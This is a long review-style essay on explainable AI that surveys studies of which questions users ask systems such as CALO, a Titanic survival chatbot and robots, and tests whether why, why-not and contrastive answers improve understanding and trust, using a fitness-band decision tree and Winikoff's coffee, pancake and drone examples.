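Software that carried out tasks raised similar questions long before these robots did. In *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems*, McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007) proposed types of question for such programs and ways to answer each. They were working on CALO, an office assistant that learned from its user and was funded by the American military's research agency. Their companion paper, *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, describes how CALO buys a laptop by collecting three quotes, getting a form signed and sending the order to the purchasing department.

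Users can ask CALO about its progress, history, plans, timing and sources, as well as "Why are you doing this?" The researchers show that this last question can have several true answers. If CALO is collecting quotes, for example, it could say that the purchase requires them (its purpose), that the user has supplied a specification (why it was able to start), or that it has only two of the three quotes (why it hasn't stopped). A user who is tired of waiting will want the last answer.

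To learn what people would ask, the researchers interviewed ten employees of SRI International, a research institute, who had used CALO for about two weeks. Unlike the participants who watched the robot videos, they had first-hand experience with the system, but they knew beforehand that the interview would be about trust and understanding. Many wanted to know where CALO's information came from, which resembles the concern behind "how did you know". The study can't show how common each type of question is, and Wachowiak and colleagues point out that its categorization came without a dataset of users' questions.

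### What designers remember and what users ask

The most widely used list of questions about prediction models comes from *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). They started with existing explanation techniques and listed the questions each could answer. Their "question bank" covers a model's data, outputs, accuracy and general logic, as well as why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions. It also includes a type that Lim and Dey did not have, "how to still be this", which asks how much could change without altering the result. For example, a borrower might ask how far her income could fall before the bank turned her down.

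Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 IBM designers who worked on products such as clinical and supply-chain tools. The designers recalled or suggested 170 questions that their users would ask. Some also sorted cards for the question types by priority, and they often put the card for why and why-not questions at the top. What-if and how-to questions shared a card that did not rank high, and only three of the 170 questions were of either type.

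This is almost the reverse of the ranking in the robot study, but the two rankings measure different things. The designers judged what their products should deal with first, and no users took part. Why and why-not questions shared a card, so the ranking can't show which of them mattered more.

Users of the products also had to act on the model's output, whereas people watching a video of a stranger's robot making tea had no decision that depended on the robot's reasons. For example, one designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but a smaller problem may need only a phone call.

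Several designers reported that "why" questions came up when an output was unexpected, as Miller would predict. They also found that available techniques could answer "why" but not "why not". One designer had tried LIME, a popular method that identifies the features that contributed most to a prediction. LIME could show that a garment was predicted to sell badly because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

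As in 2009, the low demand for what-if answers may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Few commercial products offered them, and several designers thought of uses for them when interviewers raised the idea. The designers also said that people ask about a model's data and outputs when they start working with it, and about particular results from day to day. This fits the suspicion that first encounters with a robot draw too few why questions.

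Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, checked the question bank against actual users by watching 12 art historians use a program that searches museum collections for similar images. Each art historian thought aloud during a search of about 25 minutes connected with their own research. The researchers did not encourage them to say what they wanted explained, so their questions were about as spontaneous as a study of this kind allows.

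The historians repeatedly asked questions that weren't in the bank, so Sipos and colleagues added 11, including "What does this button do?", "Which museum is this painting from?", "Why did the program show me these pictures before I had searched for anything?" and "Does it learn from what I do?" The historians also often asked who had made the program, which the researchers connect with how reliable it seemed to them. Liao and colleagues had deliberately left out ordinary usability questions, but users who don't know what a button does will ask about it even if they can't tell whether the model or the screen is confusing them.

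Sipos and colleagues identified types of question but did not aim to rank them by frequency. They also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is. They compare their results with a study by Kim and colleagues of 20 people who used an app that identifies birds. All of those users wanted practical information to help them work with the app, but the users who wanted details of how it worked were mostly technical professionals. The designers in Liao and colleagues' study likewise expected people with a background in AI to ask more about a model's general logic.

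The question bank has proved more useful as a starting point than as a finished list. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea with a method in which designers choose explanation techniques based on users' questions, then evaluate the design against the same questions.

### Questions typed to a model about the *Titanic*

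The collections from IBM and the museum search contain no usable frequencies. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, counted the questions people typed in 621 conversations with a working chatbot over two weeks. The chatbot talked about a model that predicts whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Users could enter their own age, sex and ticket class, or use the details of a ready-made passenger, and then ask anything.

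Why questions appeared in 73 of the conversations and what-if questions in 72. How-to questions, in which people asked how to improve their chances, appeared in 24. Only one conversation contained a question that the researchers called contrastive. Each conversation counts once for a type of question, even if the person asked "what if I were older?" ten times.

The near tie between "why" and "what if" differs sharply from both Lim and Dey's figures and those of the robot study, probably in large part because of the setting. Most of the users came from the data science community, where people are used to varying a model's inputs. The chatbot could already answer what-if questions, and some users may have seen a demonstration. A model of who survived a shipwreck in 1912 also gives users little to do except change the passenger and see how the prediction changes. Some users did this without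 asking a what-if question, by entering one passenger after another and comparing the predictions.

Kuźba and Biecek labelled only one question contrastive, but they reserved that label for questions about why two passengers received different predictions, which is only one of the contrasts that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish. They put "Why is my chance so low?" under "why", although the asker clearly expected a higher chance. The single contrastive question is therefore not evidence that people have no use for foils. Kuźba and Biecek also put "How was this calculated?" under "why", whereas Wachowiak and colleagues might have put it in another category. Percentages from different collections therefore can't be compared directly, even when both collections have a "why" category.

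Many of the users asked for no explanation. At least 253 of the 621 conversations contained none of the question types that Kuźba and Biecek counted, and the number is higher if some conversations contained more than one type. Studies that require participants to write questions can't show how often users would ask none.

### Chat assistants

There is little evidence about what people ask a general-purpose chat assistant about its own answers. None of the collections described so far shows this, and neither do several others that are more closely related.

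*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners who use explanations of machine learning models. They liked the idea of asking a model everyday questions such as "why did you make this decision?" Of the 26 respondents, 24 wanted to do so without learning any commands, and 17 thought the system should choose the type of explanation. The respondents were describing a tool they wanted, so their answers can't show how often people would ask each question once they had it.

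In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise talked with a language model about explanations of an image classifier. They asked 87 questions about basic concepts, such as "What is a deep learning model?" The explanations also prompted some to ask whether Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier, could be wrong. But these questions were about another program, and people may ask different things when they doubt what a chatbot itself has told them.

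Other recent collections contain questions that developers expect people to ask. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bank of 112 questions for different kinds of user. For *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025) wrote ten sample requests for each function of an explanation chatbot and used Google's Gemini model to generate similar ones. Such requests are useful for training a chatbot to recognise what a user wants, but they can't reveal questions that nobody on the team thought of, and the art historians asked 11 such questions.

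With a chat assistant, as with the robot's written report, the user sees a result but little of how it came about. The older studies therefore support the guess that people would ask a chat assistant many questions about details and sources, as CALO's users did, and fewer about its motives.

Counting these questions would be difficult because "why" has an extra ambiguity in a chat. If Maria asks an assistant whether she can drink wine with her antibiotics, and it tells her not to, she may type "why?" She probably wants to know what the combination would do to her, but she could also be asking what made the assistant give that answer.

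## Do "why" and "why not" answers improve understanding?

A user may be happy with the answer to a "why" question and still be unable to predict what the system will do next, so researchers have to test understanding after taking the answers away. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) did this in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, using a system simple enough for a program to derive every answer automatically. People who had read why answers scored 80.0% on the test, compared with 74.2% for those who had read why-not answers and 61.7% for those who had read no answers.

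These figures support a qualified yes, at least for a small system with fixed rules. The reason the "why not" answers did less well is harder to determine, but it matters because a designer can fix bad wording more easily than a bad choice of question.

### How a decision tree can answer four questions

The system in the study used a decision tree to choose between two possible outputs based on three inputs. A decision tree is a series of checks in which the result of each check determines the next one, until the program reaches an output. The tree below is an invented example for a fitness band that checks the wearer's heart rate, then pace, then body temperature, and stops as soon as it can decide.

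| Path | Heart rate | Pace | Body temperature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 100 or less | Not checked | Not checked | Not exercising |
| Running | Above 100 | Above 5 km/h | Not checked | Exercising |
| Warm | Above 100 | 5 km/h or less | Above 37.5 °C | Exercising |
| Cool | Above 100 | 5 km/h or less | 37.5 °C or less | Not exercising |

Suppose Maria has been pedalling an exercise bike for five minutes. Her heart rate is 120, her pace over the ground is zero and her temperature is 37.0 °C. The band follows the cool path and shows "not exercising".

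The program answers "why?" by listing the checks that led to its output: "because your heart rate is above 100, your pace is 5 or less and your temperature is 37.5 or less."

To answer "why not exercising?", the system needs a path that ends in "exercising." Suppose it picks the running path. It compares Maria's readings with the conditions on that path and reports the ones she doesn't meet. Her heart rate meets its condition but her pace doesn't, so the answer is "because your pace is not above 5."

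To answer a how-to question, the program starts with the output the user wants, here "exercising", and finds the paths that lead to it. It then lists the conditions on those paths, which are a heart rate above 100 and either a pace above 5 or a temperature above 37.5. To answer a what-if question, the program runs the imagined readings through the tree. If Maria asks what would happen at 38 °C, the program follows the branch for temperatures above 37.5, and the output changes to "exercising".

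All four answers come from the tree that produced the output, so they are faithful. The answers in Lim and Dey's scenario experiments of the same year could not be faithful in this way, because the researchers had written them by hand for imaginary applications. A faithful answer can still include unnecessary information. Maria's heart rate is on the list because the band checked it, but with her pace and temperature as they are, the band would show "not exercising" at any heart rate.

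### Learning from 24 examples

Participants studied 24 examples of the system at work. Some saw explanations with the examples, while a control group saw only the examples. Everyone then took tests without explanations, so a good score had to come from what they had learned. The control group's score shows how much people can work out from examples alone.

In the first experiment, 53 people learned about a system that recognised whether somebody was exercising. People already know a good deal about exercise, so a participant who sees a high heart rate and a fast pace can guess the output without having learned anything about the tree. Such guesses raise the control group's score and hide some of the benefit of explanations. Prior knowledge can also lower a score. Most people would say that Maria is exercising on her bike, and if they answer from common sense, they will get the invented band's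 output wrong, however clear its explanations were.

Lim and colleagues therefore made the inputs abstract in their second experiment. When inputs have no everyday meaning, participants have no prior beliefs about which values should produce which output, so any difference between the groups is more likely to come from the explanations.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019) addressed the same problem while keeping realistic settings. Participants read logical rules for a self-driving car, emergency triage and a hand game, and judged what each program would do. Some programs behaved sensibly, and others were deliberately designed to behave badly. One car, for instance, would merge left when there was a vehicle to its left. Participants who relied on their sense of how a car ought to drive would get this case wrong, so they had to read the rule. But this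 design also asks people to set aside what they know, which is a different skill from learning how an unfamiliar system works.

### How large the gains were

The second experiment had 158 participants in five groups, about 32 in each if the groups were equal. One group received no explanations, and each of the others received one kind of answer.

| Answers seen while learning | Test accuracy | Share of the possible gain | Trust, from 0 to 4 |
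|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | – | 2.46 |
| Why not | 74.2% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Why | 80.0% | 48% | 3.26 |

The "possible gain" is the distance between the control group's score and a perfect one. For why answers, the calculation is:

(80.0 − 61.7) / (100 − 61.7) = 18.3 / 38.3 ≈ 48%

The control group got 38.3% of items wrong, compared with 25.8% for the why-not group and about 20% for the why group. The why-not group therefore made about 33% fewer mistakes than the control group.

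Both kinds of answer improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gains of that size. The gains are large for about a sentence of text beside each example. Each why answer contains one complete path through the tree, so if the examples cover every path, the different answers together give a participant all the rules. For the invented band, that would take only four sentences. People in the why group still made mistakes on a fifth of the items, either because they hadn't put the rules together or because they couldn't remember or apply them by the time of the test.

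Lim and colleagues conclude that why-not answers led to lower understanding than why answers but to adequate performance. Performance here means getting test items right, while understanding means being able to state the system's rules. The researchers checked participants' accounts of the system for correct and extraneous rules.

Performance and understanding can differ in this way because an incomplete rule often gives the right output. Someone might believe that the invented band shows "exercising" only when the heart rate is above 100 and the pace is above 5, without noticing that temperature also matters. She would still predict every case correctly on the resting, running and cool paths, and would go wrong only on the warm one. If the four paths came up equally often, she would score 75%. Her test score alone would not distinguish her from someone who knew all the rules but was careless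 with a quarter of the items.

Although why answers succeeded here, participants in Lim and Dey's other 2009 experiments rated them the least useful of all. The two results are compatible because those participants judged answers about everyday applications and never took a test, so they had no chance to find out what an answer had taught them. The comparison suggests that a designer who chose explanations by their usefulness ratings might drop the kind that teaches best.

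### Trust rose too, but only one gain was significant

Trust followed the same order as accuracy. Compared with no explanation, why answers raised trust by 0.80 points on a five-point scale (0 to 4), a significant difference. Why-not answers raised it by 0.54 points, which was not significant. The study's title groups the two kinds of answer together, which is fair for accuracy, but the results don't show that both increase trust.

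The lack of a significant difference is also not evidence that why-not answers leave trust unchanged. With about thirty people per group, variation between individuals can easily hide a real difference of half a point. The experiment therefore seems to leave the effect of why-not answers on trust undecided.

The abstract inputs make the trust scores harder to interpret. A cyclist whose fitness band labels her as idle knows that it is wrong and can trust it less, but a participant who sees a system turn three meaningless values into one of two meaningless outputs can't tell whether it is any good. The scores may therefore reflect how comfortable people felt with a system they could follow, rather than a judgement that its outputs were correct.

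### Did both groups receive the same information?

Lim and colleagues regarded the why and why-not answers as logically equivalent, but their why-not answers reported only one path to the other output, which is generally too little for equivalence. The weaker result for why-not answers may therefore come from a difference in content, not only from how people read them.

The answer Maria got, "because your pace is not above 5", is true but nearly useless to someone on an exercise bike, whose pace over the ground will stay at zero. It leaves out the warm path, which she also missed by half a degree. If the program had picked that path, she would have learned that the band will count her exercise once she warms up.

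*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines both kinds of answer for a single case. A why answer is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. "Smallest" means that every value in the set is needed. A why-not answer is a smallest set of input values such that changing those values, and no others, can change the output.

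By this definition, Maria on her bike has two why-not answers. One contains only her pace and the other only her temperature, because changing either would be enough. The one why answer contains both her pace and temperature, but omits the heart rate that the band's own list included.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each kind of answer can be built from the complete set of the other kind. A why answer must contain at least one value from every why-not answer and no unnecessary values. Mathematicians call such a set a minimal hitting set. A set of values guarantees the output only if it blocks every way of changing the output, so it has to hold fixed at least one value in each possible change. In Maria's case, the why answer must include both pace and temperature because it has to block a change in either.

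If she receives only the why-not answer about pace, she can't use the theorem to derive the why answer, because she doesn't know about the other change that the why answer has to block. She might wrongly conclude that a low pace guarantees "not exercising", when the warm path also has a low pace.

The gap in the invented example occurs in any tree that uses three inputs, has two possible results for each check, and has only two outputs. Such a tree needs at least three checks, so it has at least four paths, and at least one output must lie at the end of two or more of them. When someone asks why the system did not produce that output, an answer that reports one path leaves out at least one other. So if the 2009 tree had this form and used all its inputs, its one-path answers to some why-not questions were incomplete.

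How much information a participant misses over 24 examples depends on which path the program reports. Suppose the invented band always reports the path with the fewest failed conditions and breaks ties by choosing the first one in the table. It would mention pace to Maria on the bike, and heart rate to someone on the warm path who asks "why not 'not exercising'?" Across every possible combination of readings, no why-not answer would mention temperature. A participant could read all of these answers carefully and never learn from them that temperature, one of the three inputs, mattered. The why answers for the warm and cool paths both include it. Nothing suggests that the 2009 program used a rule with this flaw, but the example shows that the two groups could have received very different amounts of information.

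"Why" answers taken from a path can also be incomplete. If Maria is sitting on her sofa with a heart rate of 80, the band follows the resting path and answers "because your heart rate is 100 or less." That is enough to guarantee the output, but so is the combination of her low pace and low temperature, which the band did not check. If her heart rate rose above 100 during a horror film, the band would still show "not exercising", and the earlier answer might leave her puzzled.

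Experts can miss such alternatives even in a tiny decision tree. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook example that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips anything long, reads short items that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if she knows the author. For a short item that starts a new thread and is by a known author, they judge "by inspection" that the only why answer is that the item is short and starts a new thread. But being short and by a known author is also sufficient, since she reads such items whether or not they start a new thread. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because their own theorem yields the missing answer, but it shows how strongly the path a program took can suggest that there was no other reason.

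A program could easily have reported every why-not answer. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a procedure for doing this in trees with two-valued inputs. For each path that ends in the other output, the program lists the values that keep the present case off that path. It then discards any list that contains all of a shorter one. The remaining lists are the complete set of why-not answers. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, so the procedure is manageable even for large trees. But the complete set can be too long for readers. Laksa's users complained when it gave them nine reasons, and a large tree can have many more paths than that.

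The gap of 5.8 percentage points between the two groups therefore has at least two possible explanations. People may find why-not answers harder to use, or the why-not answers may have contained less information. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a group that received every why-not answer. If that group did as well as the why group, the missing paths would be the likely cause. However, this comparison would also be flawed, because the added group would have more to read.

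### Negatives, and rules that belong together

Lim and colleagues attribute the weaker result to negative wording and to participants' failure to combine two rules into one. Psychologists have good evidence that negation is difficult. According to *Contrary to Expectations*, people make more errors with negative sentences than with affirmative ones and take longer to read and respond to them, at least when the sentences appear without context.

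*The Processing of Negation and Polarity* describes one account of the difficulty, in which readers first work out the affirmative content and then reverse it. A participant who reads "pace is not above 5" would first picture a pace above 5. In the competing account, people grasp the negative meaning at once. Researchers haven't settled which is correct.

Participants no longer had the explanations when they took the tests, so relying on memory may have made things worse. *Scaffolding the human partner by contrastive guidance in an explanatory human-robot dialogue* cites research in which negation hampered recall and, in some studies, produced false memories. A participant who remembers "pace", "above 5" and "exercising" but forgets the "not" may still reconstruct the correct rule, since a pace above 5 does count towards exercising, but she will have the rule backwards if she attaches the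 condition to the wrong output.

Some evidence from logical explanations supports the idea that people can find one statement easier to understand than another that is logically equivalent. In the 2019 study of driving, triage and hand games, participants answered 60 questions about rules that the researchers had rewritten in logically equivalent forms. The length of a rule and the use of negated connectives, such as "neither of" and "not both of", had significant effects on comprehension. Most of the other logical properties that the researchers varied made little difference. However, "not both" is a harder construction than "not above 5", and the participants had the rule in front of them while they answered.

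Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, however, because it is easy to remove. "Your pace is not above 5" means the same as "your pace is 5 or less". Reworded this way, Maria's why-not answer is just one part of her why answer, which also lists her heart rate and temperature. Any remaining disadvantage would have to come from what the why-not answer leaves out, or from how people interpret a reason they take to be the only one.

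The difficulty of joining rules is easier to see when Maria is on the sofa. If the band compares her readings with the running path, its why-not answer is "because your heart rate is not above 100 and your pace is not above 5." Neither change would be enough by itself to make the band show "exercising", but a reader who treats them as separate rules may think that either would be. This mistake is easy to make in English because people often list two reasons when each would have been sufficient. Someone who says "I didn't go because it was raining and I was tired" might have stayed home even without the rain. The why answer on the sofa has only one part, so it doesn't create this confusion.

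Why answers can also have several parts, as Maria's did on the bike, but those parts together guarantee an output that the participant can see. With a why-not answer, she has to reverse each failed condition, combine the reversed conditions with any that the case already meets, and link the result to an output that didn't occur. Someone could do most of this correctly and still learn only part of the rule, which would fit the finding that the why-not group performed adequately while understanding less.

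People don't always treat "why" and "why not" as separate questions. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) is about programs that infer someone's goal from their actions. When asked why an agent had one goal and why it did not have another, some people gave the same answer to both questions. They apparently considered the evidence for the one goal reason enough to reject the other.

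### Why the other two answers did less

What-if answers did not improve on having no explanation, and how-to answers brought only a small benefit. Judging by the tree, what-if answers may not have helped because each one gives only some inputs and the resulting output, which makes it one more example. Participants had already seen 24 examples, and the control group's 61.7% shows how much people learned from them. More examples would help most if participants chose them to test a guess, for instance by changing one input and holding the others fixed, but they would have to know to do this.

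How-to answers also contain rules, and can contain more of them than a why answer, since a complete how-to answer covers every path to the output. But they don't identify which rule applies to the example, so participants have to match the conditions to the case themselves. The woman who misread Laksa's three how-to conditions in the library had this difficulty. Later studies have given people what-if and how-to answers in settings where they had a result to change, which tests these answers more fairly than asking people to learn the rules of an abstract system.

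### Explanations for people who expected nothing

The study's main limitation is that participants did not ask the questions. Lim and colleagues assigned each person one kind of answer and showed it whether or not the person had a question. This is a serious problem for why-not answers, as it was in Lim and Dey's ratings experiment, where participants hadn't chosen the foil either. Maria expects her band to notice that she is cycling, but a participant looking at three abstract inputs for the first time has no reason to expect either output.

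The abstract inputs of the second experiment may also have made negatives harder to understand. *Contrary to Expectations* reports that negation becomes less difficult, and sometimes not difficult at all, when a sentence denies something the reader already had reason to believe. "The train is not late" is easy to understand on a platform where everybody assumes that it is. "You are not exercising, because your pace is not above 5" would likewise respond to something Maria is actually thinking. The abstract inputs removed beliefs that had interfered with the first experiment, but they also removed the expectations that make a why-not answer worth reading. This made the test of learning cleaner but probably less fair to why-not answers.

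Expectations also affect the demand for other explanations. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed people scenarios with a program that classifies texts and asked which explanation they would prefer. When the output matched what people expected, most wanted no explanation. Many of the explanations in the 2009 study may have been unwanted for the same reason, particularly in the later examples, when participants had begun to see how the system worked. The why group still learned from them, perhaps because they knew or suspected that a test was coming.

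By then, though, some participants will also have had expectations that turned out to be wrong. A person who has formed a theory after fifteen examples has a real foil, the output she expected, when the sixteenth contradicts it. Researchers could use this by having people predict each output before they see it. After a wrong prediction, "why not?" would be the participant's own question, and researchers could use the test scores to check whether she learned more from why-not answers on those examples than on the ones she had predicted correctly.

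### From one small tree to other systems

The tree was small enough for a person to learn completely, which is seldom possible with a modern prediction model. An explanation of one output from a large model gives the user a sample of its behaviour, and she has to guess how far that sample generalises. So it isn't surprising that later results vary more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found mixed results on whether explanations improve objective understanding. Telling people which inputs mattered most, or what would have changed the output, helped in some of the studies, but in others explanations did not help.

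*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports an experiment on programs that recommend something to a group of people with different tastes. Neither written explanations nor more elaborate ones that added graphics improved participants' objective understanding. Participants also rated their own understanding lower after trying to apply it in six test tasks than they had before. The survey describes the same drop in other studies that asked people to apply their understanding.

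People can also feel they understand a system better without performing any better. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Contrastive rules made people feel they understood the app better but did not help them predict its advice. Lim and colleagues could not have distinguished their own result from this kind if they had only asked participants how well they understood the system.

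## Does naming the alternative make a "why" answer better?

In Lim and colleagues' 2009 experiment, each participant read either why answers or why-not answers. A user who asks "why X instead of Y?" combines the two questions. She wants only the reasons for X that also explain why the system didn't do Y. Naming Y, the foil, should therefore shorten the answer.

Naming the alternative makes little difference with Maria's fitness band, which has only two outputs. If she asks why it shows "not exercising", the only alternative she could have in mind is "exercising". Naming the alternative matters more when a system could have done several things, as a robot or an assistant usually can.

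### How a foil filters an answer

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes how a program can use a foil to shorten its answer. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent chooses its actions based on its goals and beliefs. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, but it is available only when she is there. The shop sells good coffee at a high price.

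The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. The program finds six explanatory factors for the question "Why did you get your own card?", but only two remain when the question adds "instead of a colleague's".

| Explanatory factor | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|
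| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | No |
| A staff card was available | No |
| Ann was not in her office | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No |
| It had its own card | Yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes |

The program can do this because it stores its goals and actions as a tree, with getting coffee at the top and the three ways to get it as branches below. The kitchen branch later divides into the two cards. The program finds the point where the path to the fact separates from the path to the foil, which here is the choice of card. It drops the goals and conditions above that point because they apply equally to both cards. It also drops the conditions for any earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes that a person who asks about one action found nothing odd in the actions before it.

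Naming a different foil does not always shorten the answer. If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. Some of these are irrelevant, such as Ann's absence, which rules out her office but does not explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. Winikoff's rules are therefore looser than Lipton's account of contrastive explanation, which requires a difference between the fact and the foil.

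When the user names no foil, the program considers every action it could have taken instead and keeps any factor it would keep for at least one of those foils. This is cautious but may not shorten the answer. In the coffee example, the answer again includes all six factors because going to the shop is one of the possible foils.

Winikoff also used 1,000 randomly generated trees to measure how much a specific foil shortens answers. Once the full answers had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same, however long the full ones became. Contrastive answers could spare users the long lists that annoyed people in the Laksa study, as long as they still include the reasons users want.

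### Which answers people preferred

To find out whether people like the shorter answers, Winikoff ran an online survey about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. He received 161 responses and analysed 104. Participants were split into three groups of about 35 and read three scenarios about each system. After each scenario, one group read a full answer, another a contrastive answer and the third no explanation. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive answers for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

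| What the system did | Reasons in the contrastive answer | Main reasons found only in the full answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home | It had not collected them yet and wanted to make pancakes | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make pancakes | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready | Full |
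| Drone flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Its battery was low | Full |
| Drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and had supplies to deliver | Its battery was not low and it had no new requests | Neither |
| Drone flew towards a depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | The supplies were still undelivered and its battery was not low | Neither |

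The contrastive answer was shorter in all six scenarios, so participants weren't simply choosing the shorter answer. "Neither" also hides some strong opinions, since responses in the depot scenario formed two clusters, one favouring each kind of answer.

The preferences appeared only when people could compare the two answers. Earlier in the survey, when each group saw only one kind of answer, the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the explanations' quality or amount of detail.

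### When the foil removes the reason people wanted

Winikoff suggests that people disliked some contrastive answers because they had never considered the foil. In the spatula scenario, the program's foil was tossing the pancake in the air. "Because I have a spatula" explains why the robot didn't toss it, but a reader who took the spatula for granted may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. It did so because the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason from the answer. The answer also didn't mention tossing, so the reader couldn't tell which question it addressed.

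The charging scenario shows the problem more clearly. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. Most readers would presumably want to know why it was not flying to the rescuer. The contrastive answer was that the drone was flying to the station instead of charging because it had not arrived yet. The low battery was a reason both to fly to the station and to charge, so the filter removed the one fact that would have explained the drone's behaviour. Naming the foil only showed readers that the answer addressed a different question from theirs.

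The program's choice of foil was still reasonable by its own logic, since flying to the charger and charging are closely related actions. People also tend to ask about similar alternatives. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller expects "Why crow rather than magpie?" to be a more likely question than "Why crow rather than emu?" But alternatives that are close together in a program may not seem close to its user. The drone's program compared flying to the charger with charging, while somebody waiting for a rescuer would naturally compare it with helping her.

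The filter may also remove information that people value even when the foil is right. In Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues' *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants rated 13 explanations of a self-driving car's actions in a driving scenario, and they rated those that gave the car's purpose higher than counterfactual ones. Winikoff's filter removes any purpose that the fact and the foil share. This did no harm when the robot mixed by hand, since everyone knew it was making pancakes. But a passenger may not know the purpose of her car's turn off the motorway, and she won't learn it from an answer that compares two exits.

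### Did the contrastive answers increase trust?

People who read contrastive answers trusted the robot (p = .009) and the drone (p = .042) significantly more than people who read full answers did. But neither group differed significantly from people who read no explanation.

| Explanation | Median trust in the robot, out of 5 | Median trust in the drone, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
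| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The table has two figures for each full answer because Winikoff's paper is inconsistent. The medians for full answers are 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in the comparison with contrastive answers, but they are reversed in the comparison with no explanation. Full answers come last either way, so the mistake affects the size of the gaps but not the order.

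The order of the medians does not show why the two groups who read explanations differed. Contrastive answers may have raised trust, full answers may have lowered it, or both. Comparing each group with the one that got no explanations could have settled this, but that group's median was between the other two and did not differ reliably from either.

There is better evidence that full answers did some harm. In the spatula and charging scenarios, participants who had read full answers were less sure that the system had done what it should than those who had read no answer. People preferred the full answer in these same two scenarios, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the answer that made people doubt a system that, in Winikoff's view, deserved their trust.

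Winikoff speculates that the full answers were too long or too complex. Their content may also have been a problem, at least for the drone. In the charging scenario, the drone had just accepted a request, yet it said in its full answer that it had received no new ones. In the two later scenarios, it was supposed to deliver supplies, but its full answers mentioned a task of guiding the rescuer. The contrastive answers left out these confusing statements, so part of their advantage may have come from the omissions and had little to do with the foil. A fairer test would compare contrastive answers with equally short answers that keep different reasons from the full answers.

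Winikoff's exclusions are another reason for caution. He removed 30 people who had failed at least one attention check, which is common practice. He then removed 27 of the remaining 131 because their answers to a single question about trust did not match their answers to a longer questionnaire. The single question came after every scenario and the questionnaire only after every third one, so people whose trust changed during the study could look inconsistent, and they may be the people the explanations affected most. Since trust was also one of the main outcomes, the result would be more convincing if it held for all 131.

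Participants rated how well they understood each decision, but the experiment did not test whether they understood the systems. They rated their understanding significantly higher with contrastive answers than with full ones in only one of the six scenarios (p = .041). If the type of answer made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence even about perceived understanding.

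### Understanding a system and judging its mistakes

Other researchers have tested contrastive answers with tasks that have right and wrong answers. In *Towards Accountability* (2021), Omeiza, Webb and colleagues studied explanations of automated driving with 101 participants. The kind of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. According to Winikoff, people given contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than those given ordinary why answers, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. The study included a quiz, described in Omeiza's 2022 thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, so the result for understanding probably reflects people's performance and not just their opinion of it.

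It makes sense that a foil would help more with accountability than with understanding. To decide whether a car was at fault in a collision, people have to compare what it did with what it should have done. "The car changed lanes instead of braking because a lorry was close behind" gives them both sides of that comparison, but they can't use it to predict what the car will do at the next junction. The foil is also easy to guess after a collision, since nearly everyone who asks wants to know why the car didn't avoid it.

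In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of contrastive explanation for an app that helps people manage diabetes. This is apparently the insulin app whose contrastive rules did not help people predict its advice. Rule-based explanations gave the boundary between one piece of advice and another. An invented example is "take less insulin than usual because you plan to exercise for more than half an hour". Example-based explanations described past situations in which the advice had been right or wrong.

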